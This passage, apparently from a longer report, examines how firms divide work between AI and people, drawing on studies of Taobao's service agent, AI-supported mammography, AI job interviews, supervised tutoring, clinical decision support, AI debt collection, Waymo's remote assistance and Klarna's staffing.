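The AI agent may have left slightly more problems unsolved in standard chats. The estimated increase in repeat contact was 2.3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Analysing the data by the hour instead of by the day gave an increase of 2.5 points, which was unlikely to be chance.

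The other chats improved although the AI agent had no part in them. Workers who supervised the agent had as many chats open as before, but the agent was handling some of them. The workers switched away from their other customers less often and were away from each chat for about six seconds less. Alibaba's suggestion assistant seems to have had the opposite effect on its best users, who left customers waiting longer.

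### Four ways a chat could go

Two monitoring programs could pass a chat to the supervising worker. One triggered a technical escalation when a request was beyond the AI agent's abilities, for example when a customer changed the subject partway through. The other triggered an emotional escalation when a customer expressed frustration or doubts about who was answering. Workers could also take over on their own initiative. The AI agent completed the remaining chats alone.

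Wang and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one that a worker without the AI agent had handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of AI agent's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Emotional escalation | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Takeover by the worker | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
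| No escalation | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

The lengths in this table are converted from the researchers' estimates on a logarithmic scale. Wang and colleagues read those estimates directly as percentages. This makes little difference for small changes, but it gives a fall of 64.6% instead of 48% and a rise of 40.8% instead of 50%.

After a technical escalation, workers solved the problem about as often as workers who had handled the whole chat, and customers were just as satisfied. The AI's failed attempt mainly caused a delay.

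More surprisingly, customers also gave much lower ratings to chats without escalation, even though they got their answer in about half the time and were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think the likely reason is the AI agent's style of communication. When each fall in ratings is weighted by its share of chats, the chats without escalation account for about two-thirds of the AI agent's total loss in ratings, so better escalation would have recovered only part of that loss.

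A firm can allow for this by adding the cost of lost goodwill to a, the cost of using AI. If customers' dislike of the AI costs 2 euros per chat even when its answer is right, a rises from 0.50 to 2.50 euros, and the threshold for a 40-euro mistake rises from 0.81 to 0.86.

### Why late takeovers failed

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat, after the customer had become frustrated. Technical escalations and workers' own takeovers came much earlier, when customers were only moderately annoyed.

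Workers also seem to have tried less hard after an emotional escalation. They sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical one. A language model rated their messages as asking for less information, offering fewer solutions and taking less initiative, but showing as much empathy. Wang and colleagues compare this to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect their efforts to fail.

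There are other possible reasons. The AI agent may already have asked the useful questions and offered the obvious solutions before a late takeover. Pay may also have mattered, since workers received a quality bonus for their other chats, while the researchers mention only volume-based pay for standard chats. That could explain low effort on standard chats in general, but not why workers did less after emotional escalations than after technical ones.

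Whatever the reason, a worker who takes over from a failing AI may have a higher q than one who starts fresh. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the six-point rise in repeat contact means q rises from 0.08 to 0.14 once a customer is angry. For a 1,000-euro mistake, the threshold then falls from 0.92 to 0.86. The lower threshold alone would send fewer angry customers to a person, but the AI's own chance of success has probably fallen further by then. A takeover may therefore still be worthwhile, though it achieves less than it would have at the start.

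The more useful calculation is whether to let the AI try at all. If F is the average cost to the firm when the AI's attempt fails, a person should take the case from the start if:

p < 1 − (h − a + qL) / F

If nobody notices the failure, F equals L and the formula is the same as the original. If someone always notices and a worker then does as well as at the start, F is h + qL, or 85 euros for a 1,000-euro mistake. The threshold is then below 0.01, so the AI can try almost everything first. If the customer is angry and q is 0.14, F is 5 + 0.14 × 1,000 = 145 euros and the threshold is 0.42. If the firm also loses 100 euros of goodwill, F is 245 euros and the threshold is 0.66. The AI should therefore start fewer cases when people are worse at rescuing failed chats.

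Earlier warnings would reduce F. A monitoring program could react to the first sign of annoyance, such as a customer repeating a question, but this would mean more false alarms and longer queues. Some customers will ask for a person before a program detects anything, and California's 15-minute rule will require firms to respond regardless of their threshold.

### How far to trust the comparison

Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI agent, but it did not randomly assign chats to the four outcomes. The matching accounted for the subject, the mood and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's past performance, but it could not account for what would have happened later in the chat.

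This matters most for emotional escalations, which are by definition chats in which the customer became frustrated. The matched chats only began in a similar way, and most of those customers may have stayed calm. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a human worker too, so the table probably overstates the harm from the AI agent and the late takeover. The ratings are also few, with only 446 rated chats across both groups in the emotional comparison.

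Timing can't be the whole explanation either. Workers' own takeovers came early, as technical escalations did, but were still rated half a point lower than matched chats. Workers may have stepped in when they saw something the programs hadn't detected, such as a customer who was already losing patience.

The AI agent was also an early one, developed by Alibaba in May 2024, three months before the experiment. It followed the same written procedures as the staff. A current model would probably finish more chats without human help and detect frustration sooner. Only a newer experiment could show whether customers would now rate its correct answers as highly as a person's.

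### Sorting by risk before anyone acts

A firm can avoid some late takeovers by sorting cases before anyone acts on them. Breast screening is an unusually well-tested example. In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to choose which scans a second radiologist should read.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a screening process in which AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, and a radiologist always made the final decision. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The AI also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more, but radiologists had instructions to read the scan themselves before switching the marks on.

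The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this method or to two radiologists without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results in January:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
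| False alarms (women recalled who had no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they are often aggressive and screening may have missed them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 of these cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

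A person sees every scan, and the AI's score only determines whether to pay for a second reading, so the economics differ from those of a hand-over threshold. Suppose a second reading costs 10 euros and a missed cancer costs 20,000. If the second radiologist would catch a missed cancer in one of every 10,000 low-risk scans and one of every 200 high-risk scans, a second reading is worth an average of 2 euros for a low-risk scan and 100 euros for a high-risk one.

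The radiologists were told to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Their decisions spared about 400 women a recall, though that figure alone does not show how many of them had cancer. Hernström and colleagues conclude that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. The trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether low-risk scans needed a radiologist at all. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting from that of the marks or of knowing the score.

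Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). The trial used one AI system and one make of scanner in one part of Sweden. A larger trial has just started at 30 sites in England (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

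Other researchers have looked at letting AI clear low-risk scans on its own. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past scans. Having radiologists read only the scans the AI rated high-risk would have cut their reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Whether this is acceptable depends on how a health service weighs missed cancers against radiologists' time.

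A risk score can also direct other scarce resources. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial of women whose mammograms looked normal but whom AI rated as high-risk. The rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an extra MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not.

An insurer could use the same method to give its riskiest claims to two handlers as soon as the claims arrive. The method would work less well for live chat, because a customer's first message may be vague and the customer may lose patience, whereas a mammogram is complete when the AI scores it and does not change while it waits. Taobao sorted its chats in advance, yet people still took over 65% of those that went to the AI agent.

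### Specialist supervisors or mixed roles

A firm that uses an AI agent can have some workers only supervise it, or have everyone supervise it while also handling ordinary chats, as Alibaba did. Wang and colleagues think specialists might spot trouble earlier and be more willing to intervene. However, specialists could lose touch with the problems customers bring, and dealing with one angry customer after another could exhaust them.

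The strain may be smaller than this suggests. Only 13% of the takeovers on Taobao were emotional escalations, while 68% were technical and went about as well as ordinary chats. But if a better AI agent solved most of the technical problems itself, a larger share of the chats left for specialists would be with angry customers.

Mixed roles had a clear benefit on Taobao, because supervisors gave their other customers more attention. This raised ratings by only 0.091 points per chat, but it applied to 94.2% of chats. Ratings fell by 0.412 points on standard chats, which were the other 5.8%. Averaged over all chats, the gain was 0.086 points (0.942 × 0.091) and the loss was 0.024 points (0.058 × 0.412). The difference of about 0.06 is close to the overall estimate of 0.055, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

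If both effects stayed the same size, the gain and the loss would balance when the AI agent handled about 18% of chats. Beyond that, average ratings would fall. But the effects would probably change as the AI agent handled more chats. Workers might give their remaining chats still more attention, or they might have to watch so many AI chats that they had less attention to give. The case for mixed roles is therefore strongest while the AI agent handles a small part of the work.

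Alibaba had no specialist supervisors, so the experiment measured only the mixed arrangement. A firm could test full-time supervision by randomly assigning some workers to it for a few weeks at a time. Rotating them back to ordinary chats would limit the strain and the loss of skill. The firm should compare results across all its chats, because specialists might improve the AI agent's ratings while other customers lost the extra attention they had received from workers in mixed roles. It could also check how soon the specialists take over chats from the AI agent and how often those customers return.

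## Who gathers and who decides in hiring, teaching, medicine, debt collection and driverless taxis

On Taobao, the AI agent talked to the customer and chose what to do until a worker stepped in. Firms in other industries have divided the work differently. At one recruitment company, AI interviews applicants and people decide whom to hire. A taxi company has people explain confusing scenes to its cars, but software still does the driving.

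### Hiring: AI interviews and recruiters choose

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. Applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines who passed an initial screening were randomly assigned to an interview with a recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. The voice agent disclosed at the start that it was AI. It used the same interview guide as the recruiters, and both could adapt their follow-up questions to the applicant. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and decided whether to offer the job, and applicants knew that a person would decide.

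The main comparison in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) covers 53,660 applications that went directly to a recruiter or to the AI. Recruiters made offers to 8.70% of applicants in the recruiter group and 9.73% in the AI group, so applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

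The share of applicants with offers who lasted a month rose by about 4% with AI-led interviews (1.17 / 1.12 = 1.04). Recruiters may have been more generous when they reviewed the AI's interviews, since the only human-led interviews they reviewed were their own. But if generosity explained the extra offers, those offers should have gone to weaker applicants, and the share who lasted a month should have fallen.

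The AI covered more of the required topics on average. In a revision of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) emphasise its consistency. When recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the apparent differences between applicants come from the interviewers. The AI reduced this variation while still responding to what each applicant said. In the revision, Jabarian and Henkel also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

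Recruiters gave the AI's interviews less weight than their own, and relied more on the language test. If the AI's interviews were more informative, this could be the same mistake radiologists made when they gave an AI's evidence too little weight. It could also be sensible, because a recruiter who only reviews a conversation may miss something the interviewer would have noticed.

Applicants rated interviews with the AI and with recruiters similarly, although they found the AI less natural. A smaller share reported gender discrimination with the AI (3.30%) than with recruiters (5.98%). Given a choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it. However, 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to a machine, and technical faults affected 7% of interviews. Recruiters also needed about twice as long to review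 the AI's interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

These were junior jobs with a standard list of questions, so the result may not hold for senior posts. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company.

### Teaching: AI drafts and a tutor approves

In the hiring experiment, recruiters saw the AI's work only after the interview. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial in which a human tutor checked every message from the AI before a student saw it. Eedi runs a maths platform for schools, and LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini model with extra training for teaching.

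The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When students got the first question in a unit wrong, some received a pre-written hint and the others entered a chat. The platform randomly assigned each chat to a tutor alone or to LearnLM under a tutor's supervision. In supervised chats, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it.

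| Correct answers | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised LearnLM did at least as well as a tutor alone on all three measures. The largest gap was 5.5 points, on the next topic, but it could be due to chance because its 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The LearnLM Team estimate a 93.6% probability that the supervised AI was better on this measure.

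Much of the interpretation was done before the chat began. The platform linked each wrong answer to a likely misconception, and LearnLM received an explanation of that misconception along with the question. A service firm rarely has such a clear explanation of a complaint. The LearnLM Team say the trial offers limited evidence about subjects such as history, where answers depend more on interpretation.

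The 17 tutors approved 74.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged, or 76.4% counting those in which they changed only one or two characters, such as by deleting an emoji. Of the 926 drafts they changed, 44.3% needed a different pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking students to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of the changes adjusted the tone. One tutor liked to greet students she had helped before, but LearnLM had no record of earlier sessions. A firm could supply that record more easily than it could get LearnLM to judge when a teenager has lost patience.

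Tutors found no harmful messages and only five factual errors. But this review seems to have covered only the drafts that tutors had changed, so it would have missed errors in drafts that tutors approved unchanged. The trial also had no group that used LearnLM without a tutor, so it cannot show how much the tutors' changes helped students learn.

### Medicine: a clinician decides and AI checks

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians treat patients and AI checks for mistakes. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green tick means the AI has found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice the officer can ignore. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but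 can leave the decision unchanged.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 40,000 visits to clinicians with and without the AI Consult tool. Doctors who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated a random sample. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 6 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits) in the group with AI Consult.

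Clinicians had to learn to use the alerts. AI Consult also ran silently for the group without access, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At the start, both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, which suggests that clinicians with the tool often ignored it. Penda then coached the clinicians with the tool and showed each one how they compared with their colleagues. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and later reached 13%.

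Such comparisons carry a risk, because clinicians may start aiming for green ticks. The doctors' separate ratings are therefore important. Doctors found treatment errors that the software had missed in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment. Some of these were probably matters of opinion, since two doctors who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error.

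OpenAI funded that study and helped to analyse it. Researchers from outside both companies led a later randomised trial, though some of Penda's staff were among the authors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), experts again rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes as better with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no effect.

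Failures were so rare that even a useful tool might not have produced a clear difference. If AI had prevented a fifth of them, a group of about 4,700 patients would have had 75 failures instead of 94. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such groups by about 13. The tool may matter most in unusual cases. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that AI Consult had led her to refer a child who would otherwise "have just gone home", and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

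Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts judged the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases, including at least 521 of the 805 in which the clinician did not fully follow the advice.

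By the experts' standard, clinicians who departed from the advice were wrong more often than right, so they failed the test of human correction. But the experts might have been too harsh, because they worked from records. A clinician in the room may have known that the patient could not afford a test or had already tried the recommended drug.

### Debt collection: AI calls first and people take over

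Debt collectors ask people to give something up, whereas a job interview or a maths lesson offers them something they want. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese online lender whose AI phones people who have missed a payment. The AI answers their questions, explains what will happen if they do not pay, and tries to get them to promise to pay.

Each month the lender took a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). People made all the calls for half of these debts. For the other half, AI made the calls through day 5 and people took over on day 6. By day 5, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue money than people had. The gap shrank to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30.

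This hand-over went better than the late ones on Taobao, perhaps because it was scheduled rather than triggered by a customer's anger. Still, the remaining 0.8 points hardly shrank over the next 11 months. For a year, borrowers first contacted by the AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late with each monthly payment.

Nearly all debts of 300 yuan or less stayed with the AI permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below that limit with those just above it, which should be similar in other ways. The AI's results were 9 points worse after about a month and still about 5 points worse after a year.

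Human callers phoned almost one more time per day than the AI, which explains part of the AI's worse results. But the AI also did worse when the researchers compared only the first call that each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but the share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and the share who paid that day was 18 points lower.

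Borrowers who promised to pay were less likely to keep the promise if they had made it to the AI. The AI obtained fewer promises, presumably from the borrowers most willing to pay, so those promises should have been more reliable. Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel less obligation to a machine, or less shame in front of one.

The AI's limited skill is another possible explanation. The AI dates from around 2021, and its conversations were 31 seconds shorter on average. But when borrowers first heard from a less effective human caller, such as an inexperienced one, the effect on repayment disappeared within days, whereas the effect of the AI's calls lasted a year. Choi and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment in which AI sold loan renewals as well as skilled staff did, but its success rate fell by 80% when it disclosed at the start of the call that it was AI.

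Newer models talk much better, but they can concede too much. *Everyone is unique* (2026) tested 16 language models as debt collectors, with another model playing the borrower. Most agreed to repayment plans that the borrower could afford, but they recovered too little money because of their concessions. Since the borrower was simulated, the test cannot show whether a real one would feel bound by a promise to a machine.

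Even after counting the wages it saved, the AI only matched human callers on small debts and did worse on larger ones. An upgrade raised what the AI collected in the first five days by 3 percentage points, but human callers then collected 3 points less on day 6. The total stayed about the same, apparently because the upgraded AI had already collected the easier debts.

All these figures measure success for the lender. A borrower who resists a persuasive caller may be avoiding a debt or may be buying food first. If people feel more obliged to a human voice, a lender can benefit from that feeling and can also exploit it.

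### Driverless taxis: a person interprets and the car decides

Waymo's driverless taxis reverse the usual arrangement, in which software advises and a person decides. The car gathers information with its sensors and interprets most scenes itself. When a scene is unclear, it can send a question to a remote worker. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of traffic cones in an unusual pattern. The worker can watch live video from the car, rewind it and see a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected, then say which lane the cones close. In the hardest cases, the worker can suggest a path. The software can use or reject the advice, and it controls the car throughout.

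Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for its 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is one worker for every 43 cars, which works only if the cars seldom need help. In *Written Testimony* to the US Senate, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña (2026), said that the company's cars had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries as human drivers over the same distance in similar conditions. This figure covers the whole service, so it does not show how much the remote workers contributed.

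The written testimony does not mention those workers, but senators asked about them at the hearing. Asian Journal reports that Waymo executives confirmed some were in the Philippines and said they did not drive the cars. A special response team in the United States could move a stopped vehicle, a small exception to the rule that staff only advise, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

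An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how much a remote worker's advice can matter. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

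The software had stopped correctly and then followed a wrong human interpretation. Suppose, for illustration, that the software had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were active, and that remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. The odds would start at 9 to 1. A "No" is 49 times as likely when the signals are off (98% against 2%), so it would change the odds to 9 to 49, or a 16% chance that they are on. That risk is far too high when children are boarding and waiting takes less than a minute. The car should therefore have stayed stopped or requested a second opinion, even if its remote workers were usually right.

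The software had made similar mistakes without human help. A month earlier, Waymo had agreed to a recall because its cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a school bus and then drove on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company said an update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

Senator Edward Markey's office argues in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that the Austin incident casts doubt on the industry's assurance that cars will reject dangerous advice. It also criticises Waymo because half its remote workers are overseas and hold driving licences from the countries where they work. The worker in the Austin incident was in Michigan, so if they were trained and licensed there, overseas staffing could not explain the error. None of the seven companies Markey questioned would disclose how often their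 cars need help, so outsiders cannot tell how much the service depends on people.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the safety specialist Koopman goes further and argues that the remote workers are drivers "in a very real sense". The European court's reasoning about credit scores supports this view. If the software relies heavily on a worker's answer, the worker has in effect made the decision, even though the car controls the wheels.

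Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation before crossing, and by about 5 p.m. the requests were arriving faster than workers could answer them. Cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion. An hour later the company suspended the service. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area that day, though not all of them involved dark signals.

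The average number of cars per worker doesn't show this problem. If 500 cars sent a question at once and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 workers would need more than three and a half minutes to answer them all. Waymo has since added a way to mark an area as blacked out, so one person's interpretation can be used for many cars.

Remote workers respond only to requests from the car, which is another weakness in an emergency. A car that misinterprets the scene may not send a request. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes the limits of this arrangement when the public needs someone to step in urgently.

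### What the five cases say about human roles

| Case | Who gathers | Who interprets | Who decides | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | AI | AI during the interview, then a recruiter | Recruiter | More offers, and more hires who stayed a month | Technical faults and slower reviews |
| Teaching | The platform and AI | AI, with prepared explanations, and a tutor | Tutor | Possibly learning on the next topic | AI's questions frustrated some students |
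| Medicine | Clinician | Clinician, with AI checking | Clinician | Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No clear harm, but no clear gain in patients' health |
| Debt collection | AI, then a person | Whoever is calling | The lender sets the terms and the borrower decides whether to pay | Lower wage costs | Less money collected and more late payments |
| Driverless taxis | The car | The car, and a remote worker when the scene is unclear | The car | Fewer serious crashes than with human drivers | A wrong answer at a school bus, and queues for help |

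The cases only partly fit the claim that people should interpret and decide. People made the final decision in hiring, teaching and medicine, and something improved in each. But none of those studies tested AI deciding alone, so they show augmentation but not whether there was synergy. In medicine, the experts' review of the red alerts even suggests that patients might have received better treatment if clinicians had followed the AI more often.

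Hiring offers the best support for having AI gather information and people decide. The AI and the recruiter did mostly separate jobs, which was also associated with better joint results in the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. At Penda, the AI and the clinician judged the same case, and the clinician had to work out who was right. The results may differ for other reasons, however, since whether someone keeps a job for a month is easier to measure than whether a clinic prevented a rare complication.

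In driverless taxis, people still help interpret situations, but software makes the immediate decision. This makes sense when a car must react before a remote worker could answer. But three Waymo executives decide in advance whether new software is safe enough to use, and so judge how much risk is acceptable on millions of later journeys. This is consistent with the economists' argument for human judgement, which doesn't require a person to weigh the consequences again in every case.

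In teaching and debt collection, people's advantage over AI had less to do with working out facts. Tutors noticed when students were losing patience, and borrowers took a promise more seriously when they made it to a person. Human debt collectors could keep their advantage even if AI became better at every part of the conversation, because it depends on how the borrower regards the caller. This doesn't carry over to hiring, where most applicants who had a choice preferred an AI interviewer, perhaps because they didn't owe the interviewer anything and wanted a convenient appointment.

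To test whether people need to make the decisions, a firm could record what AI would have done, as Penda did when it ran its tool silently. In hiring, the software could record its choice before the recruiter decided, without showing it to anyone. The firm could then check whether the hires the software would have rejected left sooner than the others. It would learn nothing about applicants whom the recruiter turned down and the software would have hired, unless it gave some of them the job.

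## What happened to staffing and skills

Most of the trials described so far lasted weeks or months, but a firm's division of work between people and AI has to last for years. In that time, AI may do less or more than managers expected. The people who check its work may lose the skill to do so, or leave without anyone to replace them.

### Klarna's assistant

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments. In February 2024 it launched an assistant, built on OpenAI's models, that answers customers' questions and manages refunds and returns. According to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did as much work as 700 full-time staff. In the same month, customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and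 customers were as satisfied as they were with human staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

The satisfaction figure is less impressive if the assistant mostly answered easy questions and passed the difficult ones to people. Service workers would then have earned the same ratings on harder cases, and might have earned higher ones on easy cases. The assistant may also have handled some conversations without solving the customer's problem. The technology writer Gergely Orosz tested it in 2024 and praised it for not making things up, but found that it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed him on. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him as writing, "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support."

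In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which led to "lower quality". Klarna promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. It also began a pilot with freelance service workers who could work remotely and set their own hours.

This was closer to an adjustment than the U-turn described in news reports. Klarna had taken on only two of the freelancers at that point, and a spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "very much still AI-first". The assistant still handled two-thirds of all enquiries, according to the trade outlet CX Dive. One aim of the pilot was to replace Klarna's thousands of outsourced workers. OODA Loop reports that Klarna wanted its new staff for "higher-end" conversations that it had previously outsourced, so they were mostly taking over work from other people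 rather than from AI.

Klarna admitted to lower quality in the same month that it reported no drop in customer satisfaction. Both can be true if most customers ask simple questions. For example, 90 in every 100 customers might do so, and their average rating might rise from 4.2 to 4.3 because the assistant is fast. The other 10 might have complicated problems, and their average rating might fall from 4.0 to 3.1. The overall average would stay at 4.18. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that many of Klarna's enquiries were simple and repetitive, but that customers with more complicated ones complained of generic answers.

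By November 2025, Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million compared with what the company would otherwise have spent. Klarna spent $50 million on customer service and operations that quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier, but it had 32% more customers, so its cost per customer fell by about 10%.

That trend has since reversed. Klarna (2026) reported costs of $55 million for the first quarter of 2026 and $58 million for the second, each up from $51 million a year earlier. The second-quarter costs rose by 14% while the number of customers grew by 8%, so the cost per customer rose by about 5%. Klarna may be spending more on good human service, as it said it would, but these costs also include other operations. It can afford the increase, since revenue grew by 27%. In November, Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers,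 7% more than a year earlier.

Customers still start with the AI assistant. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, they can ask it for a person or request a callback if it cannot solve their problem. People still make some important decisions. For example, Klarna's rules let service workers write off the debt of a customer who is seriously ill or recently bereaved, if the circumstances justify it. The workers must weigh the lender's loss against the customer's hardship, which is judgement in the economists' sense.

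The annual report also shows why Klarna's staff numbers are poor evidence about customer service. Klarna outsources its customer service and does not count those workers in its workforce. Klarna (2026) announced in February that its headcount had fallen by 49% since 2022, and many people took this as a measure of what AI had replaced. The figure would not include any workers that suppliers laid off because the assistant had taken over their chats.

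Siemiatkowski expects Klarna's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year, according to Fortune (2026). If Klarna replaced nobody, it would have 1,920 employees after two years. It could replace about half of those who leave and still reach 2,000 in four years.

### A bank's reversal and a larger cut

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, and said that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer the phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the workers keep them.

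The bank's own figure was weak support for cutting 45 workers. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 330 hours of work, enough to occupy roughly nine full-time workers.

Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed it to cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it had moved hundreds of support staff to other jobs and no longer needed to replace those who left. Salesforce sells AI agents to other firms, so it has a commercial reason to publicise such a cut.

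### How common cuts and reversals are

A survey by the research firm Gartner gives a better idea of what is typical than stories like these, which reach the news because they are dramatic. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 21% of the 275 customer service leaders surveyed said their organisations had cut service workers because of AI. Those organisations had cut an average of 16.7% of the workforce over 18 months. If all the organisations were the same size and the others had cut nobody, that would be about 3.5% of service jobs overall.

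Another 7% of the leaders, about 19 people, said their organisations had rehired after cuts, and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all the rehiring followed cuts made because of AI, about a third of the organisations that made such cuts had already reversed them at least partly. The survey does not show how many workers they rehired, so a firm that cut 50 people and rehired five would count as having reversed its cuts.

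Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027. Kathy Ross, one of its analysts, blames firms that cut staff before AI has done what they expect of it. This seems to be what happened at Commonwealth Bank. Ross says rehiring is expensive because a firm must recruit and train people and rebuild the knowledge it lost with the old staff.

Of the leaders, 45% reported a hiring freeze and 20% reported forced reductions. 71% were moving service workers to other roles within customer service, and more than half had hired specialists to support AI. A hiring freeze attracts little attention because nobody loses a job, but it affects the people the firm would have hired, many of whom are young in customer service.

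### Young workers in payroll records

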